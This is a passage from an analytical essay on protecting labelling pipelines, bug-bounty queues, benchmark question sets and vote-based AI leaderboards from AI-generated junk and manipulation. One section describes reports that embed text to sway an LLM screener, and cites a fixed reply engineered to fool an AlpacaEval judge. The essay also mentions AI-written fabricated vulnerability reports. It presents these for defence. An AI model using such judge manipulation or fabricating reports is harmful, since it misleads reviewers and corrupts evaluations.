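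Zhang and colleagues argue that copiers who use different models are less of a concern, because their answers differ and older methods can detect them as outliers. This is less reassuring for current models, because Hossain found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The similarity also helps the operator, since one leading model's labels should partly predict another's. But the error correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, so an operator who samples a small model to save money may miss most of the copying.

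Partial copying is harder to detect. If someone copies half their tasks and their peers are honest, their expected score halves, from 0.15 to about 0.08 in the example above. Over 73 tasks, the average number per person in the MTurk data, chance moves a score by about 0.08 in either direction. The operator would need about 300 tasks from each person to halve that noise, and even then someone who copies half their tasks would look much like an honest labeller with below-average accuracy.

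Honest labellers can also score badly when the model is nearly always right. If 98% of the comments that the model calls toxic really are toxic, an honest labeller with 80% accuracy scores only 0.014, which is too close to the zero a copier scores to distinguish over any realistic number of tasks. The labeller and the model usually both recognise a toxic comment, and the model makes very few errors for people to agree on. Zhang and colleagues add that if models become much better than people at a task, the remaining agreement between people may consist of shared mistakes, which the method would then reward. They therefore recommend the method for subjective tasks and for tasks where human experts set the standard. It will suit fewer factual tasks as models improve.

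Some operators don't mind if labellers use a model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, found that summaries a classifier attributed to a model kept 40% of the original's essential keywords, compared with 31% for summaries it attributed to people. The summaries attributed to a model were also more alike. When the researchers told workers not to use AI, even the summaries attributed to people kept fewer keywords. Penalising model use could therefore reduce quality for an operator who only wants accurate summaries.

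A low score therefore means the labeller added little beyond what the operator's model had already supplied. That is a good reason to ask whether the task needs a person, but it isn't proof of dishonesty, especially if the instructions never mentioned AI.

### Acting on a low score

A score with an AUC of 0.85 still misclassifies many labellers. If the scores of honest labellers and copiers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of honest people catches about 43% of copiers. Among 1,000 labellers of whom 100 copy, excluding everyone below that threshold would remove about 43 copiers and 45 honest people.

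Giving a flagged person's answers less weight is the mildest response, because it protects the data without taking away anyone's income and is easy to reverse. If several people's answers look like copies of one another, the operator can give the whole group the weight of one labeller, which raised accuracy from 80% to 90% in the earlier example. Reducing each person's weight a little would not be enough, since a large enough group would still outvote everyone else.

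The operator can then retest the people it flagged, preferably with a different kind of test. If it used the ten questions described earlier, which people usually get right and the chatbot usually gets wrong, about 41 of the 43 flagged copiers would fail, along with one or two of the 45 flagged honest people. Repeating the same score on new tasks would work less well. If the two results were independent, requiring two low scores would reduce wrongful flags to about two people, but it would catch only 18 of the 100 copiers. An honest labeller whose tasks are unusually hard might also fail twice. Retesting only flagged people would miss the 57 copiers who escaped the first threshold, so the operator should also give the ten questions to a random sample of the people it didn't flag.

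A wrong score does less harm when high scores earn a bonus on top of a base wage that covers the time spent than when low scores reduce that wage. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) warns that schemes which reward effort can disadvantage people who have little time or don't know the task well. The operator can reduce this risk by giving newcomers some practice tasks that don't count towards the bonus, and by basing the bonus on several hundred tasks instead of a single batch.

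An operator can reasonably exclude a labeller who fails the retest and can't explain the result, if the instructions clearly ruled out model use. It should first look for another kind of evidence, such as an implausibly steady pace or many mistakes that match one chatbot's. If it finds none, it can move the labeller to tasks where model help is acceptable and keep their earlier labels at a reduced weight.

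## Screening submitted questions and reports before human review

Scoring labellers works when many people answer the same tasks. A security report or test question usually comes from one person, often a first-time contributor, so an expert has to judge it on its merits. Reviewers can close obvious junk quickly. Casey Ellis, who helped build the bug-reporting platform Bugcrowd, writes in *Needle problem?* (2026) that the greater burden comes from reports that look plausible but take a skilled person an hour to rule out.

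He relays figures from a talk by Joe Miller about Microsoft's own queue. Microsoft now receives around 10,000 submissions a month, ten times as many as before, and finds nothing to fix in 24% of them, down from a peak of 42%. An engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported problem doesn't exist. At that rate, the 2,400 reports with nothing to fix take at least 2,400 hours a month, which is full-time work for about 15 people.

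### What a screen saves and what it loses

Suppose 100 reports arrive, five of them are genuine, and each takes an hour to review. A screen rejects 90% of the junk and wrongly rejects 5% of the genuine reports. On average, 9.5 of the 95 junk reports get through, along with 4.75 of the genuine ones. Reviewers are left with about 14 reports, a third of them genuine, and save almost 86 hours. The operator loses an average of one genuine report for every 400 submissions.

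That saves about 343 hours for each genuine report lost. This is an excellent trade for test questions, which can be replaced, but it may be a poor one for a flaw that lets strangers take over a server. Ellis says that Bugcrowd designed its queues so that a real vulnerability would almost never be rejected. Wrongly accepting a report wastes an hour, but wrongly rejecting one leaves the flaw in place and teaches the researcher that reporting isn't worth the effort, and the next person to find the flaw may not report it.

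Even without a screen, a team that can't read every report will miss some genuine ones. If five of 100 reports are genuine and each takes an hour to review, a team with 20 hours that picks reports at random will, on average, find one genuine report and miss four.

| Policy | Hours of review | Genuine reports found | Genuine reports missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 100 | 100 | 5 | 0 |
| Read a random 20 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
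| Read what passes the screen | About 14 | 4.75 | 0.25 |

A screen can also be too strict. If it rejected 99% of the junk but 30% of the genuine reports, reviewers would see four or five reports, 79% of them genuine. The operator would save another ten hours but lose 1.25 more genuine reports. The share of genuine reports in the queue is a misleading measure of a screen because it leaves out the reports the screen rejected.

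Losses also add up when an operator uses several screens in a row. If five screens each wrongly reject 5% of genuine reports, and their errors are independent, together they reject 23% of genuine reports. It is safer to let a screen reject a report only when the result is close to conclusive, and otherwise to use the result to decide which reports the experts read first.

### Required evidence and automatic reproduction

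GitHub, which pays people who find security flaws in its code-hosting site, tightened its rules in May 2026. Under the rules in *Raising the bar*, a report must include a working *proof of concept*, a demonstration that carries out the attack it describes. A report that only explains what a weakness could lead to now counts as incomplete. Reporters must also check the output of any tool they used and read a list of findings that GitHub doesn't accept. If they submit a finding on that list, GitHub closes the report, which can lower their standing on the reporting platform HackerOne.

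GitHub says it welcomes AI-assisted findings if the researcher has reproduced them. This rule is easier to enforce than a ban on AI, which would require GitHub to work out whether a person or an AI wrote each report. It also moves some of the work back to contributors, who can have a chatbot describe an imaginary flaw in seconds but cannot supply a working demonstration of it.

An operator can run many submitted demonstrations automatically. A program starts a clean copy of the software, runs the submitted code and records whether the claimed result occurs, such as a crash or access to a restricted file. The operator has to supply the clean copy, because a reporter could supply one with the protections switched off. The copy should have no internet connection and hold no passwords or private data, because the submitted code may be hostile.

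Reproducing a reported behaviour shows that it happens, but a person still has to judge whether it is a security flaw. GitHub gives the example of Git hooks, scripts that can run automatically when someone works with a copied project. A demonstration that a malicious hook runs would always succeed, but hooks are supposed to run, and GitHub leaves users to decide which projects to trust.

Other flaws are real but hard to demonstrate, for example because they appear only when two events happen at almost the same moment. If one of the five genuine reports in the earlier example described such a flaw, rejecting every report without a demonstration would lose it, which is four times the loss from the original screen. A separate, slower queue for such reports would reduce the loss if reporters had to explain why they couldn't supply a demonstration. Spammers would use that queue too, so the operator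 would have to cap the hours spent on it.

### Google's freeze

Google asked for stronger evidence before it gave up on one category of reports. Its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program pays for reports of flaws in free software that Google releases, such as the programming language Go. *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* quotes the team's complaint that some AI-generated reports contained made-up explanations of how a vulnerability could be triggered. For certain tiers of projects, the team started requiring better proof, such as a merged patch (a correction the project has already accepted) or a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for finding crashes by feeding programs unusual inputs.

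On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty, according to the rules page quoted in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). In a post on X, Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". It gave no reopening date but promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

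The freeze covers only flaws in the software itself, while Google's rules for the programme also cover the settings of its code repositories. Google still considers reports that arrived before October, and may accept some others through its programme for cloud products. It also directs people to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements instead of reports. A patch takes more work to write than a description of a flaw, but someone at Google still has to review it.

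The stronger evidence rule evidently didn't reduce the load enough, perhaps because it applied only to certain tiers, or because reporters ignored it and the team had to read their submissions to find out. An evidence rule saves little time if a person has to enforce it. A submission form that accepts a report only after its demonstration has run successfully would avoid that problem.

In the example with 100 reports, a freeze saves all 100 hours but loses the five genuine reports, except any that reach Google another way. This is reasonable as a short break, and curl closed its inbox for a month for the same purpose. Over a longer period, people who find real flaws in Google's free software will have less reason to report them to Google.

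### Duplicates found with the same tools

A genuine, reproducible report can still waste time if others have already sent it. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained in May 2026 that duplicates had made its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes him explaining that different people were finding the same things with the same tools.

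If 20 people run one tool on the same code, they may send 20 accurate reports of one flaw. Requiring a working demonstration doesn't filter out the duplicates, because every report has one. The operator can instead group reports whose demonstrations make the program fail at the same line of code, and have an expert read only the clearest report in each group. This is more reliable than comparing the wording, since a chatbot can describe the same flaw in many ways. If each report takes an hour to review and all 20 fall into one group, the review takes one hour instead of 20.

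Two separate flaws can make a program fail in the same place, so grouping may hide one of them. After fixing the first flaw, the operator should rerun every demonstration in the group. Any that still works points to another problem.

Duplicate reports can also help the operator set priorities. Torvalds warned reporters that if they had found a bug with AI, somebody else had probably found it too. The same is probably true of criminals, so a serious flaw that many people report should move up the queue. The operator should first check that the reports come from different people, since one person with 20 accounts could otherwise push a trivial bug to the top.

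Torvalds wants reporters to read the documentation and write a patch, so that they add something to the AI's work. This helps most when the reporter understands the code. But a model can also write a plausible patch that hides the symptom without fixing the flaw, and a maintainer may take as long to discover this as to write a proper fix.

### Priority for proven contributors

The flood of fabricated reports also hurts skilled researchers, whose reports wait in the same queue. Help Net Security quotes Shubham Shah, cofounder of the security company Assetnote, as complaining that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports. He said he couldn't see himself continuing to send his best work to programmes he had contributed to for a decade if they couldn't tell him apart from someone with no credibility. Losing a contributor like Shah does more damage than losing one report,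 because the programme also loses the flaws he would have reported later, which a count of wrongly rejected reports would not include.

Reading reports from people with a good record first can greatly increase the number of genuine reports a team finds, without requiring it to judge any report's content in advance. Suppose six of the 100 reports come from such researchers, and three of the six are genuine. The other 94 contain the remaining two genuine reports. A team with 20 hours, enough to read 20 reports, reads the six first and finds three genuine ones. It then reads 14 of the others at random and finds 0.3 more on average. The total is 3.3, compared with an average of one if the team reads 20 of the 100 at random.

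GitHub adopted a stronger version of this for reports made from 27 July 2026. *Next chapter* describes a permanent invitation-only programme with faster responses and higher payments. Researchers qualify with one critical finding, two high-severity findings, four medium-severity findings or seven low-severity findings. Members earn at least $30,000 for a critical flaw and $1,000 for a low-severity one, while everyone else earns $10,000 and $250.

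The lower public payments also weaken the incentive to send spam. With a 1% acceptance rate and a cost of $1 per report, a spammer who claims only minor flaws earns an average of $1.50 per report at the public rate and would earn $9 at the members' rate. Reaching the members' rate this way would take about 700 reports. A better-equipped spammer with a 15% acceptance rate would need about 47, which an automated system could send without much difficulty if nothing else limited submissions.

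GitHub now requires a minimum *signal*, a HackerOne score that reflects a researcher's earlier reports. People below the threshold can make up to four initial submissions while they establish a record. Suppose one valid report were enough to lift the limit. A good newcomer whose reports succeed 30% of the time would still have a 24% chance of failing four times in a row (0.7⁴) and being turned away, while a spammer with a 1% success rate would have a 4% chance of getting through. The rule separates the two fairly well, but a spammer with 25 accounts could still send 100 reports, so the limit depends on identity checks that stop people from opening multiple accounts.

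Ellis accepts restrictions on AI-assisted reports or on researchers without a reputation as a temporary measure, but considers them the wrong long-term answer. A vulnerability is a risk whoever finds it, and he sees the operator's ability to process reports as the real bottleneck. He would rather improve the quality of reports through education and better tools for researchers. His objection applies more strongly to a limit on submissions than to a priority queue, which delays an unknown researcher's report but still accepts it. That report may never be reviewed if proven contributors' reports take up all the available hours, so the operator should reserve some review time for newcomers, perhaps a fifth.

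### A language model as first reader

If too many reports remain, a language model can read them before the experts do. It can extract each report's claims, compare them with the programme's rules and give a score that sets the order of human review. HackerOne advised its customers to use AI-assisted tools this way, with human oversight. As with any detector, operators have to measure the model's errors on their own queue. Vulnerabilities that are already public make a poor test because the model may recognise them from its training data.

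A submitted report can sway the language model screening it for reasons unrelated to the report's quality. The model receives the operator's instructions and the report as one sequence of text. Developers train it to follow the instructions and treat the report as material to assess, but that training is imperfect, and a passage in the report can change the model's behaviour. The model may also rate a fabricated report highly because it has the same confident tone and orderly structure as a good one, especially if a similar model wrote it.

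In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed that a high score from a model doesn't prove that a contribution is good. They tested AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares a system's answers with those of a reference model. A system that gave the same fixed text in reply to every request achieved a win rate of 86.5%. They had designed the text to influence the judge, so ordinary filler would do much worse, and newer judges may resist that particular text.

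Suppose half of the 95 junk reports in the earlier example contain text that always gets them past the model. Reviewers would then receive 57 reports instead of 14, and only 8% would be genuine. They would still recognise the junk, so they would mainly lose time. A pipeline that accepted reports or paid rewards based only on the model's output would have no reviewers to catch the junk.

Separating a report's content from the model's instructions limits the damage if the report contains text meant to manipulate the model. The operator can remove any text that a human reader couldn't see, then pass the report to the model in a field marked as untrusted. The model should have no access to other reports, accounts or payments, and should return only a fixed set of entries, such as the affected file, the software version and the claimed effect. An ordinary program can then check that the file exists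 in that version. A manipulated model could still fill in an entry wrongly, but it couldn't approve a payment. GitHub's rules also leave this responsibility with the operator, and don't normally count feeding an AI tool manipulative text as a GitHub flaw.

Checks that run code are harder to influence, because persuasive writing can't make a failed demonstration succeed. Suppose the operator adds an automatic reproduction test with the same error rates as the model, and its mistakes are independent of the model's. Of the 47.5 fabricated reports that always get past the model, only 4.75 would pass the test. Reviewers would receive about ten reports, 46% of them genuine, but would miss about half a genuine report per 100 submissions, twice as many as with the model alone.

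The operator can estimate how many genuine reports the screen wrongly rejects by having experts review a random sample of rejected reports. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive each month, the screen rejects about 860, and experts review 50 of those. If the screen is working as intended, about 0.3% of rejected reports are genuine, and the experts will usually find none. If the screen has started to reject half of all genuine reports, about 2.8% of rejected reports are genuine, and the experts have a 76% chance of finding at least one that month.

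Fifty reports are far too few to distinguish a screen that wrongly rejects 5% of genuine reports from one that rejects 10%. To measure that difference, the operator can run a few hundred old confirmed reports through the screen, preferably unpublished ones, and count the rejections. The monthly sample is still necessary because old reports can't show how the screen handles a new kind of flaw.

### The question filter of Humanity's Last Exam

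Test questions can need a different filter, because the operator may want them to be difficult as well as correct. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI collected such questions from specialists for Humanity's Last Exam, offering shares of a $500,000 prize pool and co-authorship. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that tested each question on several leading models before it reached a human reviewer. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, judged whether each response matched the contributor's answer.

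Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Each then received one to three first-round reviews from people with graduate degrees in the field. The reviewers didn't have to verify the full solution if that would take more than five minutes. After organisers and experts gave further approval, the public exam contained 2,500 questions.

The filter saved the reviewers from reading tens of thousands of easy questions, but it also increased the share of questions with wrong answers among those they did read. Suppose 2% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong answers. The models "fail" all 20, because a correct response doesn't match the wrong key. If they also fail 5% of the 980 sound questions, another 49 get through the filter. The reviewers then receive 69 questions, of which 20, or 29%, have wrong answers.

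In general, if w is the share of submissions with wrong answers and q is the share of sound questions that the models fail,

share of wrong answers after the filter = w/(w + (1 − w)q).

As models improve, wrong answers make up a larger share of the questions that pass the filter. If models fail only 1% of sound questions, that share is 67%. Someone who writes a plausible question and invents the answer is almost certain to pass, whereas a specialist with a sound question has a 5% chance in this example. Contributors who revise a question until the models fail may also introduce an error without noticing, and the error helps the question pass.

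Reviewers therefore have to catch nearly all the wrong answers just to undo the filter's effect. If they removed 10 of the 20 wrong answers and kept every sound question, 17% of the remaining answers would be wrong. They would have to remove 19 to get back to the original 2%, which is a lot to expect from reviewers who can stop checking after five minutes.

### Errors in the finished exam

In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, estimated that about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading. It combined human review with AI-backed analysis and compared the answers with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The 29% in the example above matches this estimate only by coincidence, since the example's error rates are invented.

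Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, replied with lower estimates. In a later version of their paper, they report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set, and with about 18% in a subset on biology, chemistry and health. If one dissenting expert were enough to count an answer as disputed, the 18% would rise to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. They argue that several reviewers and a reply from the question's author are necessary, because in some cases one reviewer knew of an old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. The difference in review methods explains much of the gap between the two groups' estimates, but even the lower estimates are high for an answer key. The paper appeared in Nature as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

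The makers had already paid people to find errors. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* states that in April 2025 they deleted every error that the public had correctly flagged, along with questions that a model could answer with a simple web search, and replaced some of them from a reserve. Many problems remained. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts check all 2,500 questions with the help of several models. They accepted 668 as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

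The reviewers accepted a question unchanged only if they saw no serious ambiguity, and more than half of their error categories concern the explanation accompanying the answer, so these figures don't mean that 73% of the answers were wrong. The effect on scores is more informative. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. Some of that gain may be circular, because the models' own answers helped the experts decide which questions to change. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, though human experts made the final decisions.

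They also found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the original questions or answers. An operator can use this to screen new questions. If several models confidently agree on an answer that differs from the contributor's key, an expert should check that question first. The operator shouldn't replace the key with the models' answer automatically, since models often share mistakes, and a question that misleads all of them may be valuable to the benchmark.

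The best check is to have another expert solve each question without seeing the answer key. At an hour per question, checking everything that passed the exam's filter would take 13,000 hours. The operator could instead spend five minutes on each question, or about 1,080 hours, choose 2,500 finalists and have experts solve only those, for a total of about 3,600 hours. If some finalists failed, the operator could replace them with others from the remaining questions. Paying the prize only after this check would also give contributors a reason to get the answer key right.

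HLE's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model gets one attempt at every question, and a language model checks whether its answer matches the key. This is a safer use of a language model than judging a report's merits, because there is a short reference answer to compare with.

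In October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37%, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Even if 15% of the benchmark's answers were still wrong and every error favoured Claude, the errors could explain only 15 points of its 31-point lead.

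## Protecting model rankings built from public votes

A preference vote has no right answer, so the operator of a public ranking can't reject one for being wrong. The operator can instead hide which models a voter is judging, look for voters whose choices don't resemble other people's, and limit how much any group of prompts or models affects the result. Arena, the largest site of this kind, uses all three methods to some extent.

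### Small gaps and hidden names

Arena fits its scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It counts a win as two wins and a tie as one win and one loss, and reweights the votes so that showing some models more often than others doesn't distort the scores. It then converts the scores to a chess-style scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

A small distortion of the scores can change the order of the leading models because their scores are so close. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time. That corresponds to a lead of about 56 Elo points, or an average of three points per place.

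Hiding model names until after the vote stops people from rewarding a brand they like and makes it harder to vote for a chosen model every time it appears. Arena also discards votes in which an answer gave away the model's identity. But *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) and *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) both found that models can often be recognised from their answers anyway, so anonymity slows manipulation but doesn't prevent it.

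A visitor can keep voting after the models' names appear, because the site then draws a new anonymous pair. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* mentions a session with 118 votes, all of which counted. An operator could limit the total weight of a session's votes, since 118 votes from one person are weaker evidence of public opinion than the same number from different people.

### When two votes decide first place

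Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how many votes they would have to remove to change which model ranked first. (This is not the Huang whose cost formula appears earlier.) Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two closely ranked models. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to check whether the order changed. The method can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the order, but refitting confirms every change it reports.

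Removing just two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to swap the two versions of GPT-4 at the top of the ranking. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect because a vote moves a model's score roughly in proportion to the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a win raises its score by 0.1 units and a loss lowers it by 0.9.

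The last column of the table uses a more cautious ranking, in which models share a place if the margins of error around their scores overlap. In that column, a change means that a model joined or left the group in first place.

| Dataset | Votes or games | Removals that change the leader | Removals that change the group in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 29 |
| WebDev Arena (web design) | 10,501 | 18 | 160 |
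| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 125 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 25 |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | Not tested |

The researchers chose the most influential votes after seeing all the results, which no voter can do, so this is not evidence of manipulation. Basketball rankings are sensitive in the same way, and 17 of almost 110,000 games decide which team ranks first. When the researchers removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset, it stayed the same in all 100.

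The two decisive votes may also have been honest. A language model that reviewed them judged both atypical of most users' preferences, but a weak model sometimes gives the better answer, and some voters have unusual tastes. An operator who deleted votes because they were influential would in effect be choosing the winner. It is better to report that the two models are practically tied.

Changing the MT-bench rankings required removing 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that it took this many because experts judged the answers to 80 carefully designed questions. But MT-bench compares only six models, and they also found that rankings are harder to change when the scores are further apart. Their data can't separate the effect of better judges from that of larger gaps.

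### Testing a voter's record

To look for actual manipulation, an operator can examine each voter's choices together. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* proposes a test that starts by estimating, from past votes, how likely an ordinary voter is to make each choice. The likelihood of a record of n votes is the product of these probabilities:

L = P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(xₙ).

The test statistic is T = −2 ln L, which is larger for less likely records. The operator simulates many ordinary voters and calculates T for each. The p-value is the share of simulated voters whose T is at least as large as the real voter's. The operator flags the voter if the p-value is below 0.01.

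Suppose someone judges ten pairs, and ordinary voters choose the stronger model in each pair 70% of the time. Someone who picks the weaker model three times has a T of 12.2, and someone who picks it eight times has a T of 20.7. Only 0.16% of ordinary voters would pick the weaker model eight or more times, so the test flags the second person. Someone who picks it seven times would narrowly avoid being flagged, with a p-value of 0.0106.

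The test needs more votes than most visitors cast. In this example, even someone who picks the weaker model three times out of three has a p-value of 0.027, so the test can't flag anyone with only three votes. An attacker could cast the 696 votes from the earlier simulation through 232 accounts with three votes each without any account being flagged. To catch this attack, the operator would have to link the accounts in some other way, such as by device, and test their votes as one record.

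The test will wrongly flag up to 1% of ordinary voters by chance, and probably a larger share of honest voters whose needs differ from the majority's. For example, a model that is usually weaker may be better for someone who always writes in Hungarian, and that person's record will look more abnormal as they cast more votes. Comparing voters with others who use the same language would reduce this error.

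### Attackers who copy the public ranking

In the study's simulations, the test could detect an attacker who always voted for the target model and chose at random in other pairs. It failed when the attacker instead followed the public ranking in those pairs. Ordinary voters are most likely to choose the higher-ranked model, so each of these votes makes the attacker's voting record look more normal.

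Suppose the attacker judges 20 pairs like those above, votes for a weaker target in two of them, and picks the stronger model in the other 18. An ordinary voter would pick the weaker model about six times, so the attacker's record looks more ordinary than most honest voters' records. The operator could also flag voters who are too predictable, since an ordinary voter has only a 0.08% chance of picking the stronger model in all 20 pairs. But the attacker can avoid this by occasionally picking the weaker model.

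The study's answer is to publish slightly wrong scores. The operator adds random noise to the scores each user sees and keeps the true ones private. Honest voters judge the answers in front of them, so the noise doesn't affect their choices, but an attacker who copies the list also copies its errors. The operator then calculates

Λ = P(record if the voter copies the published scores) / P(record if the voter is ordinary).

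Suppose ordinary voters prefer A to B 60% of the time, but the noise has put B ahead on the list. A copier, who always follows the list, picks B every time, while an ordinary voter picks it 40% of the time, so each vote for B multiplies Λ by 1/0.4, or 2.5. Over five pairs like this, a copier is about 98 times as likely as an ordinary voter to follow the list every time.

Adding noise makes the published ranking less accurate for everyone who uses it. An attacker who copies the published ranking can be detected only on pairs of models whose order the noise has reversed. In the simulations, more noise caught more attackers but also moved more models out of their true places. On Arena, where three points can separate neighbouring models, even a little noise would change the order, and people who bet on the ranking would have good reason to complain.

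Noise would also conflict with Arena's openness. The company publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes so that outsiders can audit the results, and an attacker could use the same data to estimate the true order. An attacker could also ignore the list and vote honestly whenever the target doesn't appear, so that those votes contain nothing abnormal.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on 17 September 2025 the company began removing votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". Its stated aim was to remove arbitrary votes that don't reflect answer quality. This should work well against people who click at random, but it may miss people who carefully vote for a model they favour, because their votes aren't arbitrary.

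### The link to the Borda count

An attacker can also change a ranking without casting a single dishonest vote. Fleisig and colleagues trace this to an old election method, the *Borda count*, in which each voter ranks all the candidates and every candidate gets points according to how many others stand below it. Hays and colleagues give a proof of the connection. If every pair of models has the same number of votes, s, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores satisfy

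wins of model j = Σ s/(1 + exp(Rₖ − Rⱼ)),

where R stands for a model's score and the sum runs over all the other models k. The right-hand side is the number of wins the scores predict. A model with a higher score has more predicted wins, and predicted wins equal actual wins, so the Bradley–Terry order is simply the order of total wins. When some pairs have more votes than others, the two orders can differ, so the match is only approximate on a live site.

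A model's total wins depend on which other models it is compared with. Suppose B beats A in 55 of 100 votes and ranks first. A third model, C, then joins and loses 90 of 100 votes to A but only 60 of 100 to B. A now has 45 + 90 = 135 wins and B has 55 + 60 = 115, so A ranks first even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

Adding C can change the order for reasons other than chance, because models have different strengths that a single score per model can't represent. For example, C may be weak at exactly the tasks A does well.

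### Changing the votes, the prompts or the models

Fleisig and colleagues simulated three kinds of manipulation on the 100,000 Arena votes described earlier. They limited the added votes or prompts to about 10,000, and the added models to ten copies.

| Manipulation | Are the votes honest? | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic votes | No | 20 places |
| Choice of prompts | Yes | 15 places |
| Added models | Yes | 15 places |
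| Added models, then chosen prompts | Yes | 45 places |

Strategic voters favour the target model whenever it appears and otherwise vote against its rivals. The 20-place rise came from calculating the best choice for each vote. A much simpler rule produced rises of up to 15 places and put more models into the top five.

Choosing which prompts to add can change a model's rank because models do better in some areas than in others. One model rose from 33rd to 18th when the researchers added comparisons with prompts in Hungarian, and as few as 500 added prompts changed some models' ranks. The voters had chosen the answers they preferred, so testing their voting records would not detect the manipulation.

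Added models work like model C in the example above. For each target, the researchers looked for the existing model whose copies would help it most. One model rose from 19th place to 4th this way, but rises of one to seven places were more typical. Even when the researchers combined added models with chosen prompts, only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places, so the 45-place rise is an extreme case.

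The order can also shift without any manipulation. Removing all the models from one family, such as the Claude models, moved other models by up to four places relative to one another. Removing the same number of comparisons at random explained some of these shifts but not all.

These results come from simulations. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not try to move models on the live site. The copies they added repeated old results exactly, while a real new model would collect its own votes. The simulations show that a ranking of this kind can be manipulated, not that anyone has rigged Arena's. Arena said earlier that it knew of no attempts, but a well-disguised one could have gone unnoticed.

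### Giving the leading models' wins more weight

Fleisig and colleagues borrowed the *harmonic* version of the Borda count to limit the effect of added models. It gives the candidate ranked r-th 1/r points, so second place earns half a point and tenth place a tenth. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count in some elections, and Nauru uses the harmonic one. Political scientists have documented strategic voting and extra candidates in Kiribati, and think the same tactics work far less well in Nauru.

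In the version for AI models, the operator first ranks the models by how many others they beat head to head. It then multiplies the wins of the r-th model by

w = (1 − β) + β/r

and fits the Bradley–Terry scores as usual. With β at zero, nothing changes. With β at 0.75, a win by the first-ranked model counts fully and a win by the tenth counts 0.325.

| β | Average of each model's largest rise | Largest rise of any model | Pairs of models that change order |
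|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 places | 15 places | None |
| 0.25 | 2.74 places | 14 places | About 5 |
| 0.5 | 2.63 places | 10 places | About 19 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 places | 8 places | About 40 |
| 1 | 4.39 places | 12 places | About 110 |

The last column shows how many of the 1,485 pairs of models change order, which I calculated from the correlation the researchers report between the old and new rankings. They prefer a β of 0.75, which cuts the largest rise from 15 places to eight. But the average rise increases slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so small gains remain as easy as before. A β of 0.5 may be the better compromise, because it reduces both the largest and the average rise and reorders half as many pairs.

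Those 40 pairs change places even when nobody is cheating, so an operator would need to explain why a win by a strong model should count for more. The researchers tested harmonic weighting only against added models and left its effect on votes and prompts to future work. A simpler precaution is to refuse submissions of many similar models at once.

### Balancing prompts and limiting abstention

To counter voters who choose prompts that favour one model, Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups, such as languages, and giving each group equal weight. Suppose model A wins 45% of 900 English comparisons and 80% of 100 Hungarian ones, for an overall win rate of 48.5%. If someone adds 200 honest Hungarian comparisons with the same 80% win rate, A's overall win rate rises to about 54%. If the two languages had equal weight, the extra comparisons would not change the result.

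Equal weights would give A 62.5% from the start, because each Hungarian vote would count nine times as much as an English one. An attacker willing to vote dishonestly would then concentrate on the smallest groups. It would be safer to base the weights on past use of the site, which here means 90% for English and 10% for Hungarian. A would then stay at 48.5% however many Hungarian prompts arrived.

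The operator also has to guess which groups an attacker will use. When the researchers grouped prompts by traits such as creativity and mathematical content instead of language, they still raised models by up to 14 places. They therefore outline a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each additional comparison counts for less if it resembles earlier ones. This version wouldn't need fixed groups, but they present it only as a theoretical proposal.

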